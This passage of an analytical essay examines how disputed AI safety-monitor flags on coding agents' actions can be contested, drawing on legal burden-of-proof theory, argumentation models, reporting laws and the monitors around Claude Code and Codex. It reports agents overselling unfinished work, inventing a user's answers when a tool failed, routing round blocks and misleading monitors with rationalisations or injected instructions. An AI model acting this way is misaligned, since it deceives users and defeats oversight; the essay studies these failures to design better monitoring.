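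Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. A California court reasoned in 2015 that the defence already understood the method from patents and published articles. But a description of a method doesn't reveal every choice programmers made in implementing it.

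A New Jersey court took the opposite view of the same program in 2021. It noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies that supposedly confirmed its reliability. The defence could also point to FST, another DNA program, whose source code left out some of the data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt and that its documentation hadn't disclosed. Defence experts had been able to inspect FST only because a court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure, so the New Jersey defendant had evidence that most challengers lack.

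Access to inputs and outputs may not be enough. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of a proprietary risk score in sentencing because the defendant could check the answers that went into it and dispute the result. The court required a written warning about the score's limitations, but the defendant couldn't find out whether those limitations had affected his own score. Companies also argue that the software didn't make the decision. Canada's immigration authorities similarly defended a tool as just a display for officers, although it could show them risk scores and offered ready-made reasons for refusal.

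Because the 24 proceedings all concern one product, and Cen and colleagues looked for cases with disputes about access, the study is better evidence of how such requests fail than of how often they fail. They also found that when courts did compel disclosure and the system had clear flaws, the parties often settled. A settlement may compensate the person who sued, but it gives others who face the same software no ruling to rely on.

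Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A challenger who can't inspect a model might learn as much by querying it many times, given enough computing power and the relevant user logs. In the branch case, a user might not need to see the monitor's internals, because rerunning it with the branches renamed could show whether the names had triggered the flag. This works only while the company still has the version of the monitor that raised the flag, and Cen and colleagues warn that developers may update or retire a model before anyone can examine it.

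Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on an AI system's claim about a person should have to justify that claim, which would relieve the challenger of much of this work. The institution would have to state the exact claim, give the evidence for it and specify what happens if the evidence falls short. A company that wanted to discipline an employee over a flagged deletion would then have to support "the employee authorised this recklessly" separately from "the deletion was dangerous". They derive this duty partly from Indian constitutional principles, but it is not existing law.

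### When a disputed flag must be reported

A developer may also have to decide whether to report an incident while its staff still dispute the flag. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

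Few flags concern anything this serious. Three of the four types of incident in the law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already occurred. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This type doesn't require any injury, so a monitor's flag may be the first sign of it. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, so an accurate flag from such a test isn't reportable. The deleted branches would not qualify under any of the four types.

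SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". On the natural reading, a developer discovers an incident when it learns that one has happened, so a flag that investigators still have good reason to doubt doesn't start the reporting period. But a developer could then put off discovery by leaving the dispute open. US federal rules on breaches of medical records prevent this by treating a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. SB 53 has no such clause, so it is uncertain whether a developer that neglects to investigate would violate the law.

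New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the time runs from when the developer learns of an incident, or of facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with agreed amendments, her office said the deadline ran from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred.

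These two descriptions lead to different results for a disputed flag. If a reasonable belief is enough, the clock can start before the dispute is over. A flag alone from a monitor that is usually wrong probably wouldn't establish such a belief, but a flag backed by logs showing that the model had disabled a safeguard might, even if some investigators still favoured an innocent explanation. If the developer has to determine that an incident occurred, the clock starts only once it reaches a conclusion.

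This could matter under OpenAI's internal rule, which has teams pause an activity when they can't rule out a real violation within 30 minutes. At that stage they haven't determined that a violation occurred, but what they have learned may already support a reasonable belief that one did. To be safe under either wording, a developer should count the 72 hours from that point and describe the incident in its report as unconfirmed.

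## Can burdens and standards of proof be built into a pipeline?

Lawyers describe burdens and standards of proof in words that a judge or jury must interpret, but software needs exact rules. Researchers in AI and law have written such rules for legal disputes, and related ideas now appear in systems that use language models. A pipeline could use these rules to determine whether a disputed flag still stands, provided the company has decided who must prove what.

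### Premises that assign the burden of production

Most formal models of argument take a fixed set of statements and calculate which conclusions are justified. *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) objects that this ignores how the dispute has unfolded, including whether anyone has questioned a statement. Its model, Carneades, has three types of premise, and a premise's type determines who has to produce evidence.

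| Type of premise | When the argument can go ahead | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | Only if the premise meets its standard of proof | The side making the argument |
| Assumption | Until someone questions it; after that, only if it meets its standard | The side making the argument, once someone asks |
| Exception | Unless the exception meets its standard | The side opposing the argument |

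In the branch case, a company could write the argument that the deletion is unauthorised like this:

- Ordinary premise: The command deletes branches on the shared server.
- Assumption: The monitor received all of the user's messages.
- Exception: The user named these branches for deletion.

The company has to show from the start that the command targets the server. It doesn't have to show that the monitor received every message unless somebody asks, but asking is enough to suspend the argument until the company answers. The user has to produce the message that names the branches, and suggesting that one might exist doesn't affect the argument.

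Choosing a premise's type is a policy decision. If the company made "the monitor missed some of the messages" an exception, the user would have to prove it without seeing what the monitor received. Gordon and colleagues generally give the burden of production to the side with better access to the evidence. In their example of expert testimony, the expert's unreliability is an exception because it is easier to point to past mistakes than to prove that there were none. The same principle makes a monitor's reliability an assumption, because the company has the error records, much as the Post Office's supplier did in the Horizon cases.

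One drawback of assumptions is that an agent could question all of them every time a monitor flags it. A company can reduce this problem by attaching the answers to each flag in advance, for example by including the monitor's input.

Some procedures also have a burden of questioning, under which a party concedes any claim it doesn't question. In *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, Prakken and Sartor explain that Dutch and Italian civil courts must accept an uncontested factual claim even without evidence. This would be a poor rule for flags because agents often respond to a block by finding another route, which isn't evidence of whether the flag was right. Michigan's MiDAS system showed the harm that can result when silence counts as an admission. A company that adopts the rest of this model of burdens should record an uncontested flag as unexamined.

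### Standards of proof as formulas

The original version of Carneades only ranks arguments, and Gordon and colleagues did not claim that its standards of proof match legal ones. In *A Formal Model of Legal Proof Standards and Burdens*, Gordon and Walton instead have the "audience", meaning whoever judges the dispute, give each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument is applicable if each of its premises, and none of its exceptions, is accepted by the audience or meets its own standard of proof.

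Let P be the greatest weight of any applicable argument for a claim, and C the greatest weight of any applicable argument against it. Each procedure has to set its own values for the thresholds α, β and γ. Suppose a company requires P to be at least 0.6 (α) and to exceed C by at least 0.3 (β). A reviewer gives the flag a weight of 0.7 and the agent's reply, that the user asked for the deletion, a weight of 0.5. The flag meets the minimum weight, but its margin is only 0.2, so it does not meet the company's standard.

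| Standard of proof | Condition | Is the deletion unauthorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the claim | Met |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The above, and P > C | Met, since 0.7 > 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The above, and P > α, and P − C > β | Not met: 0.7 > 0.6, but the margin is only 0.2 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The above, and C < γ | Not met, whatever the value of γ |

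If the company requires only a preponderance of the evidence to hold a command but clear and convincing evidence to record a violation, it could therefore hold this command without recording one. The flag would meet the higher standard if the weight of the reply fell below 0.4, perhaps because the reviewer noticed that the request never mentioned the server.

With these weights, the opposite claim, that the deletion is authorised, doesn't meet the clear and convincing standard either. The formulas show whether a claim meets a standard, but the company still has to choose which claim needs proving.

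A pipeline can also change the standard during a dispute. Gordon and colleagues first require only a scintilla of evidence, which meets the burden of production, and then raise the standard to reflect the burden of persuasion. They apply this to the same murder trial that Walton discusses, in which two witnesses disagree about self-defence. If the two arguments are equally strong, the claim of self-defence succeeds in a criminal court, where the prosecution has to disprove it, but fails in a civil court, where the defendant has to prove it.

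The scintilla standard may seem too low, since even a worthless argument can meet it. Gordon and Walton reply that the other side can then attack the argument's premises, so a party can meet the burden of production and later fail it. That is reasonable for a court, but a pipeline that released a command as soon as the agent met this burden would do so before anyone could challenge the agent's argument.

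### Why the weights don't add up

The formulas use only the strongest argument on each side. If a second monitor also flags the deletion, with a weight of 0.6, P stays at 0.7. Gordon and Walton don't add the weights together, because arguments are rarely independent. They borrow an example from Prakken in which two witnesses belong to a group whose members are more likely to confirm each other's statements when those statements are false, so their agreement is weaker evidence than one statement alone.

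Monitors that share an AI model or a source can have a milder form of this problem, so ignoring the second flag is sometimes right. But if the second monitor used different evidence, its agreement should count. The reviewer then has to combine the two flags into one argument and judge its weight, and the model provides no formula for this.

Gordon and Walton also reject reading the standards as probabilities, mainly because the necessary statistics are usually missing, so a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean that a flag has a 70% chance of being right. But companies that run monitors often have these statistics, or could collect them by checking a sample of flags. If only 17% of a monitor's flags are right, a reviewer who gives each one a weight of 0.7 is ignoring useful evidence. Weights make more sense where nobody can count past cases, such as in a dispute over what one user meant by "old branches".

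Governatori and Maher's annotated defeasible logic offers standards of proof without numbers, because each standard is a way of deriving a conclusion. The weakest requires only that a claim has support, so a claim and its opposite can both meet it, as with a scintilla of evidence. Proof under ambiguity blocking is stricter, and proof under ambiguity propagation is stricter still. A company that uses this logic doesn't need weights, but can't express how much stronger one argument is than another.

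Carneades can block ambiguity too. Gordon and colleagues defend this on procedural grounds, since a party that hasn't met its burden has lost the point. That reasoning is risky for a company's records because it can turn an unresolved dispute into a recorded false alarm. The company can prevent this by making "the deletion was authorised" an ordinary premise of any argument for recording a false alarm.

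### Who has to remove the doubt

In standard argument games, the proponent has to defeat every counterargument outright, the opponent only has to raise doubt, and these roles stay fixed. Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion*, show that this gives the wrong result when the opponent also has something to prove. For example, a defendant in a Dutch or Italian contract case may claim to have been insane when accepting an offer, and produce a medical statement. If the plaintiff casts doubt on the statement and the judge can't decide, the law favours the plaintiff. In the standard game, the defendant would win, because the plaintiff is the proponent and has only raised doubt.

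They solve this by letting the players switch roles. The defendant becomes the proponent of the insanity claim, so the plaintiff only has to raise doubt to defeat it. In the branch case, suppose the agent points to a message that names the remote branches, the company replies that the text came from a file the agent had read, not from the user, and the evidence is evenly balanced. With fixed roles, the company has failed to defeat the agent's reply, so the flag is dismissed. If whoever wants the deletion bears the burden of persuasion on this point, the company's doubt is enough and the flag stands.

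Prakken and Sartor also let the parties argue about the burden of proof itself. They apply this to the case of an Italian man, Mr L., who possessed archaeological items. Under a 1909 law, such items belong to the state unless they were found before the law came into force. Mr L. said he had inherited items found before then, but nobody could establish when they had been unearthed. The criminal court acquitted him of theft because the presumption of innocence required the prosecution to prove that the state owned the items. The state then sued him in a civil court and won, because there he had to prove that the items had been private property before 1909.

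Both courts could have been right about the facts. Similarly, a company can keep a deletion blocked because the user hasn't proved it was authorised, and decline to discipline the user because the company hasn't proved it was unauthorised. Software that stores only one verdict for both decisions can't represent this outcome.

### Arguments with numerical strengths

Quantitative bipolar argumentation goes further than a pass or fail. Each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1, and other arguments can support it as well as attack it. A formula then calculates its final strength. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use a rule known as DF-QuAD, which first combines the supporters' strengths (s₁, s₂ and so on) and the attackers' strengths (a₁, a₂ and so on):

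support = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

attack = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

Either total is 0 if there are no arguments of that kind. The rule then moves the argument from its starting strength towards 1 or 0:

- If support is at least as great as attack, final = start + (1 − start) × (support − attack).
- If attack is greater, final = start − start × (attack − support).

Suppose the claim "the deletion is unauthorised" starts with a strength of 0.5, the flag supports it with a strength of 0.7, and the user's request attacks it with a strength of 0.5. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6. Someone then objects that the request didn't name remote branches, and this objection has a strength of 0.8. It reduces the request to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.8. In Dung's framework, the objection would have eliminated the request instead of weakening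 it.

DF-QuAD gives too much weight to agreement between monitors that share errors. Without the objection, a second flag with a strength of 0.7 raises the total support to 0.91 and the claim from 0.6 to about 0.71, even if the two monitors always make the same mistakes and the second flag adds nothing. This happens because DF-QuAD calculates support with the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens.

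*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that also gives each link between arguments a weight. A company could give the second flag's link a weight of 0.2, so that the flag would raise the claim's strength only to 0.62. The paper's main contribution is an algorithm that finds weight changes that bring a chosen argument to a desired strength. The algorithm worked well on artificial networks of arguments.

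Such an algorithm could show how easily the result of a disputed flag would change. Lowering the weight of the first flag's link from 1 to about 0.71 is enough to bring the claim from 0.6 back to its starting value of 0.5. But someone who wants the flag gone could use the same calculation to find the smallest adjustment that removes it, and then invent a reason for that adjustment. People should therefore have to justify a change in weights before they see its effect on the verdict.

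### Contesting one decision or the general model

An argumentative language model writes the arguments for and against a claim and estimates their starting strengths, and a fixed formula calculates the result. Freedman and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 for checking factual claims. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) reports that it was competitive with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers. The listed arguments and the formula fully determine the result, whereas a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

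ArgLLM-App is a web application that lets users contest such a decision. They can move a slider to change an argument's starting strength, or add supporting and attacking arguments, and the application recalculates the outcome. A user in the branch case could add the message that names the branches and see whether the application still accepts the claim "the deletion is unauthorised". The correction affects only that decision, so the next user with the same problem has to make it again.

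Dejl, Williams and Toni designed another system, ArgEval, to make corrections last. A language model first reads policy documents and builds a general set of arguments for each possible decision, with conditions for when each argument applies. For each case, the model only extracts the relevant facts. Software removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met and applies DF-QuAD to the rest. If a user corrects a general argument, the correction applies to every later case that meets its conditions.

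They tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The test had 360 short descriptions of invented patients and nine treatments, giving 3,240 recommendations to compare with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The measure was fairly lenient, since some scores counted as correct for two different labels. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched, with the best version of each argumentative method:

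| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Argumentative language model | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval | 84.9% | 88.2% |

Structured argument therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy before anyone contested a decision. To test the effect of contesting decisions, Dejl and colleagues took a middling version of ArgEval and corrected its recommendations for one patient by adjusting the strengths of some arguments about radiotherapy and clarifying the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery. The share of matches across all the patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, or about 250 more recommendations. The corrected version beat the language model alone by only about three recommendations.

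The gain probably overstates what one correction would do for a monitor. The invented patients were combinations of the same five characteristics, so a mistake about one was likely to affect many others. Disputes over agents' actions vary more. The gain also comes from a single demonstration by researchers who knew the system well.

Correcting the general argument behind a disputed flag, as well as the individual decision, would address a failure of the Robodebt scheme, which kept its faulty method even after people won their disputes. If a user shows that a monitor misunderstands the team's phrase "old branches", the company can correct the argument for everyone. But a mistaken correction would also affect everyone. Letting any user change the general rules for deletions would be reckless, so a company could let users contest individual decisions and require a designated owner to approve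 general changes.

### Policy engines for agents

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticRei, a prototype that checks each of an agent's actions against written policies. The prototype uses deontic logic, which deals with what is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. It reduces each action to who is acting, what they are doing and what it affects. A rule engine outside the language model then permits the action, prohibits it, or denies it by default if no rule permits it.

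A policy can also attach duties to a permission. In one example, an agent may install software but must then notify the company's chief information security officer. A "dispensation" can waive such a duty in specified circumstances. Where rules conflict, the policy states which has priority. For example, one rule forbids exporting regulated data, but a higher-priority rule permits it if the agent presents a credential from an authority named in the policy.

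A company could write rules for the branch case in the same way. One rule would forbid deleting remote branches. A second rule, which overrides the first, would permit deletion with the branch owner's signed approval and require that a backup be kept. In legal terms, the burden of persuasion is always on whoever wants the action to run, and the policy specifies the only evidence that meets it. An agent's claim that the user asked for the deletion would have no effect, which avoids the problem of a presumption that any reply can displace.

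But the engine has no procedure for disputing how it classified an action or whether the policy is right. It also denies an action by default whenever a check times out or fails, so a technical fault will look the same as a missing permission unless the record includes the cause. The audit record does include the matched rule and a fingerprint of the policy version, so a reviewer can find out which rules applied.

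AgenticRei made each decision in under 10 milliseconds in preliminary measurements on one machine. But the prototype only simulates credential checks, and Joshi and colleagues demonstrate it with example policies but don't measure how often it makes the right decision.

### Challenges to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers call a reason to doubt part of the case a defeater, much as Pollock does. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method, under which the developer must refute each defeater or, if it is sustained, change the argument or the system. The case remains incomplete until the developer has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

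A disputed flag can be a defeater for a company's claims about its agent or its monitor. Confirmation that the agent deleted branches without permission challenges the claim that the agent stays within its authority. If the flag turns out to be wrong, it may challenge the claim that the monitor rarely interrupts legitimate work. Flags that nobody can resolve can be classed as residual doubt, which keeps the doubt on record and makes someone responsible for accepting it.

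In practice, records of defeaters are often poor. *Defeater Cards* (2026) reports a lack of systematic methods for documenting how people identify, evaluate and resolve defeaters. This makes cases hard to audit and could allow developers to project false confidence. A log that marks a defeater "resolved" without giving a reason has the same weakness as one that marks a flag "false alarm" without giving a reason.

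*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The challenges it covers include the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and the possibility that bad code has already reached customers. The paper reports that working through such questions changed the system's design as well as its justification. This kind of review suits decisions about whether to deploy an agent or a monitor, but it is far too slow for deciding whether a single command should run.

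### Objections and replies

All the numerical methods need weights, and researchers disagree about where these should come from. Gordon and Walton leave them to the audience, and Prakken and Sartor say that logic can't supply the standards for comparing arguments. In argumentative language models, the model estimates them. The choice can matter a great deal. Dejl and colleagues tried 16 versions of ArgEval, whose match rates ranged from 44% to 88%. The eight versions in which the model also estimated the decision's starting strength averaged 66%, compared with 81% for the eight that set it at 0.5.

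A company can rely less on exact weights by checking how much they could change before the result changes. In the worked example, the flag fails the clear and convincing standard as long as the reply has a weight of at least 0.4, so reviewers who disagree about whether the reply deserves 0.45 or 0.65 can still agree on the outcome. If the result changes within the range reviewers consider reasonable, the company should treat the dispute as unresolved. The company can base the flag's weight on the monitor's measured accuracy for that type of action.

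If a language model supplies the arguments, it may omit one or misread the facts. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that models perform worse when several argument tasks are chained together, because errors carry over. They recommend linking each argument to its source passage so that a person can check it. This helps with invented arguments but not with missing ones. AgenticRei avoids part of the problem by reading the agent's structured command, which identifies the branches exactly. But no structured field records what the user meant, so a dispute over authorisation still requires someone to interpret the conversation.

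Written rules inevitably miss new cases. AgenticRei handles these by denying whatever no rule permits and by using rules that cover general categories. For example, a ban on reading health information automatically covers a new type of medical record once someone has classified it as health information. Denial by default safely blocks unfamiliar destructive commands, but it also blocks unfamiliar legitimate work, so the company needs a quick way to add permissions. Otherwise, users will have a reason to avoid the engine.

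Speed depends on how much the language model has to write. In the glioblastoma test with gpt-oss-20b, the argumentative language model generated about 6,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per recommendation, compared with about 2,000 for the model alone. The version of ArgEval that wrote the least needed about 200, because it had prepared the general arguments in advance. A company could hold the command with a fast rule engine and construct arguments only when someone contests the flag. The time people spend may be a bigger concern. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments takes longer than deciding without the system, and note that current benchmarks don't measure this.

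None of the papers on Carneades, Prakken and Sartor's logic, ArgLLM-App, ArgEval or AgenticRei tests its method on disputed monitor flags. Their evidence comes from legal examples, medical recommendations and sample policies. A direct test would need disputed flags whose correct answers investigators had established independently. It would have to count wrongly released and wrongly blocked actions and measure how long each decision took. It should also include a language model that judges the same disputes without any formal structure, since that simple alternative was hard to beat in the glioblastoma test.

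## Should the flagged agent be allowed to argue its case?

In an unattended run, the agent may be the only party able to dispute a flag before the run ends. Anthropic still doesn't let its Claude Code monitor read what the agent writes, but OpenAI's Codex reviewer does read the agent's visible messages.

### Why Anthropic hides the agent's prose

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. The original design strips out the agent's messages, its descriptions of the tool calls and the tools' output. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's own requests to the classifier also leave out read-only steps, such as file searches, and include the project's standing instructions.

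Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input because an agent could write persuasive rationalisations, such as "this target is definitely agent-owned", that lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes tool output mainly to protect the classifier from instructions planted in a file or web page.

Anthropic also tried two other inputs. When the classifier read the agent's messages and the tools' output as well, it did worse on a test of overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of the three versions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. So Anthropic kept the user's messages in the input, even though the classifier then missed a few more dangerous actions.

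The comparison is fairly weak evidence against a hearing. Anthropic published no figures for it, and it added the agent's messages and the tools' output at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing, but the first reason would apply to any long input. Also, the messages were the agent's ordinary commentary on the task, which may differ from a reply to a specific flag.

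There is better evidence that agents give unreliable accounts of their own work. Zhang had a model look for "overselling", or leading the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. It found overselling in 34.7% of sessions from a public dataset and in 5.7% of sessions from the research organisation Transluce. Most cases were mild, and they involved reports to users, not answers to a monitor. But an agent whose command has been blocked may have a stronger incentive to overstate its case. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which encourages it to treat an approval check as an obstacle.

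### What the Codex reviewer reads

The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their output. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. If the agent in the branch case writes "the user meant the remote branches too" in an update, the reviewer can read that argument.

The agent can also include a justification in its request. Cunningham's *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, an early change to Codex's code, kept this justification in a structured description of the action and stopped repeating it as background to a retry. Another early change, *prompt changes to guardian*, required the reviewer to treat the transcript and the request as untrusted evidence, ignore anything in them that tried to force an approval, and use the transcript mainly to establish what the user wanted and which data and systems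 were involved.

This lets the agent argue its case without requiring the reviewer to trust it, but it works only if the reviewer follows its own instructions. In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved. They don't report whether the agent's messages caused these errors.

Published results don't show which company's choice of input works better. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and auto mode caught 83% of real ones, but the two tests used different cases. Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test in which no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap probably comes from the agents themselves, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode.

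An agent's words can also be evidence against it. Zhang's judge could read the agent's reasoning where the transcript included it, and treated a mismatch between that reasoning and the agent's report to the user as a sign of overselling. If an agent notes privately that it could not run a test and then reports that the test passed, the note is more credible, because pressure to finish the task casts doubt only on the report. A company could therefore use what an agent writes as grounds for raising a flag but never for lifting one. The monitor would still have to read the whole passage, since an agent may consider a forbidden step and then decide against it.

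### What the agent may know

The agent has often seen facts that the monitor hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that uses a job number the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the number through a query or made it up, and a classifier that can't read the query's result can't tell which. Suppose the user said "cancel my job" and the query returned only one job belonging to that user. The agent would have chosen the right job, but the classifier could mistake its choice for a guess.

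Withholding facts from the classifier can also make it too lenient. Auto mode assumes that a repository is private unless it has evidence otherwise, and it is stricter about sending confidential material to public repositories. If the agent runs a command that shows the repository is public, Claude Code sends the classifier the command but not its output, as Anthropic's configuration guide explains. A message from the user calling the repository public would count as evidence.

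If nobody hears the agent's objection, a false flag may also go uncorrected, especially when the agent finds another way to do the task without telling anyone. A company could keep the block but save the agent's objection for later review. The reviewer would then know what to check, and a persuasive but mistaken objection would not unblock the command.

### A defence written by another model

A pipeline can have another model argue the defence instead of the agent. In Zhang's study, Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and decided whether the agent had misbehaved and, if so, whether the case was severe. While the researchers were refining Claude's instructions, they had GPT-5.6 Sol check the severe cases. It wrote the strongest argument it could that the misbehaviour had not occurred, weighed that argument against Claude's verdict, and decided whether to overturn the verdict.

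Unlike the flagged agent, the verifier had no blocked task to finish. It also came from a different company than the judge, so the two may have shared fewer errors. But it had no access to facts outside the transcript, so it could reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. In the branch case, it might find an earlier message in which the user called the server's branches "the old ones", but it could not check whether a colleague still needed them.

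The verifier also ruled on the argument it had written. In a debate, another model would answer that argument before a separate judge decided. Without an opponent, a verifier may find its own defence too convincing, or write a weak one and then reject it.

People reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed and changed the judge's instructions, so a good objection could correct the same mistake in many later verdicts. The researchers also compared the judge's results with a small set of transcripts that people had labelled. Zhang does not report how closely the two agreed or how often the verifier overturned a verdict, so it is unknown whether the defence made the judgements more accurate.

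The overturn rate alone would not show whether letting the agent argue its case makes the remaining flags more accurate. Suppose 17 of 100 flags are correct. If the agent's defence overturns 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones, about 33 wrong and 15 correct flags remain, so the share that is correct rises from 17% to 32%. If it overturns 60% of both, the share stays at 17% and the company has only discarded most of its flags. To tell these outcomes apart, people would have to check samples of both the overturned and the remaining flags.

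Zhang wanted above all to avoid false accusations of severe misbehaviour, so challenging only the severe verdicts made sense. But a pipeline that challenges only flags will miss any dangerous action that the first monitor wrongly cleared. For very destructive actions, a company could also have a second model argue against each clearance.

### Evidence the pipeline can check

One compromise is to let the agent point to evidence that the pipeline can check independently, but give no weight to the agent's own claims, because it may make those claims whether or not they are true.

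Suppose a flagged deletion has a 17% chance of being unauthorised, and agents claim to have the user's approval in 95% of authorised cases and 80% of unauthorised ones. That claim lowers the chance only to about 15%. Suppose also that a search of the user's messages finds one naming the branches for deletion in 60% of authorised cases and 2% of unauthorised ones. Finding such a message lowers the chance from 17% to 0.7%, which is below the 1.6% at which holding the deletion was worthwhile in the earlier calculation. These percentages are invented, but a company could measure the real ones from flags that people have investigated.

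Zhang's instructions to the judge follow the same principle. When an agent skips a required check and claims it didn't apply, the judge may consider the system's instructions, the user's directions and files that already existed. The judge should give the agent's claim no weight. This seems justified, because agents in the study often said that skipping tests was safe since the failures were old or unrelated, but they seldom checked.

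Claude Code already collects some evidence independently of the agent. According to Anthropic's documentation, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs a status check and shows the classifier whether any such work exists, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's word. Auto mode also allows an agent to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, and the record of its commands can confirm that it created them.

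The agent must not be able to manufacture the evidence. Auto mode trusts the remote repositories configured when the session started, but not any the agent adds later. By default, it also blocks the agent from writing to the session transcripts. Similarly, the classifier ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files because, as Anthropic explains, a repository could otherwise supply its own permissions.

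More access to facts seems to help reviewers. OpenAI trained an AI reviewer for code changes and found that letting it search the whole repository and run code improved both its recall and precision (the share of its complaints that were correct). After Apollo Research tested auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, including whether repositories were public and what state they were in. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The added context also included new rules for handling data, so facts about the repositories may explain only part of the gain.

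In the branch case, the agent might say that the branches' contents are already in the main code. The pipeline can check this by comparing the branches with the main code on the server. If the agent says it created the branches itself, the pipeline can check the agent's earlier commands. If it says a colleague agreed by phone, the pipeline has nothing to check, and the flag should stand until the colleague confirms having agreed.

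The agent's challenge should be a short pointer, such as "compare old-login with the main code". An argument needs less trust than an assertion because a monitor can check its steps no matter who wrote it. But a monitor reading a long argument may accept a bad step because it sounds plausible, which is the problem Anthropic wanted to avoid.

Even accurate evidence can mislead when the agent selects it. The agent may cite a message that permits the deletion and omit a later one telling it to wait, so the monitor has to search the rest of the conversation. Reading a tool's output can also expose the monitor to planted instructions. A fixed check that returns only "merged" or "not merged" avoids most of this risk. Claude Code lets a company's own software attach such a result to a tool call, and the classifier reads it as context from the application.

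### User consent as an answer to a flag

Consent is a hard test for this approach because misjudging it is the most common reason auto mode's classifier lets a dangerous action through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a real message from the user as consent to something the message didn't cover. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. It also took a user's approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

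The classifier made these mistakes without seeing the agent's prose, so hiding the prose doesn't prevent them. Letting the agent argue could make them more common, because it could quote the misleading message and add a reason to accept it. But Anthropic doesn't say how many misses it examined. If it looked only at the nine or so in its set of 52 dangerous actions, a majority could be just five.

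Checkable evidence solves part of the problem. The pipeline can confirm that a message exists, that the user wrote it and that no later message withdrew it. But the dispute in the branch case is about whether "clean up old branches" covered the server, and confirming that the user wrote those words, which nobody disputes, won't settle it.

Confirming who gave the consent is still worthwhile. In one session that Zhang describes, an agent had to interview the user about a plan and record the answers. The question tool was broken and returned an empty reply sixteen times, but the agent attributed specific choices to the user and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. When the user asked where the answers came from, the agent admitted making them up. A monitor that relied on the agent's file would have found detailed consent that the user never gave.

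A task can also seem to have the user's consent when one agent delegates it to another, because the first agent's instruction appears as the user's message in the second agent's session. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user actually asked for.

In auto mode, a user's consent covers only the operation and target they name. Under Anthropic's current rules, it also covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing permission. If the user lets the agent delete old-login today, the agent can't rely on that message to delete old-search tomorrow.

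Zhang's test is looser and requires only that the user knew what they were approving. A short "yes" counts if the agent has just explained which check it proposes to skip. "Just get it done" doesn't count when nothing shows that the user knew about the check.

Hiding the agent's prose from a classifier can obscure what the user agreed to. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I delete old-login and old-search from the server?", and the user answers "yes". The user has consented to those two deletions, but a classifier that reads only the user's message can't determine that. It needs the agent's question to interpret the answer, even if it gives the agent's opinions no weight.

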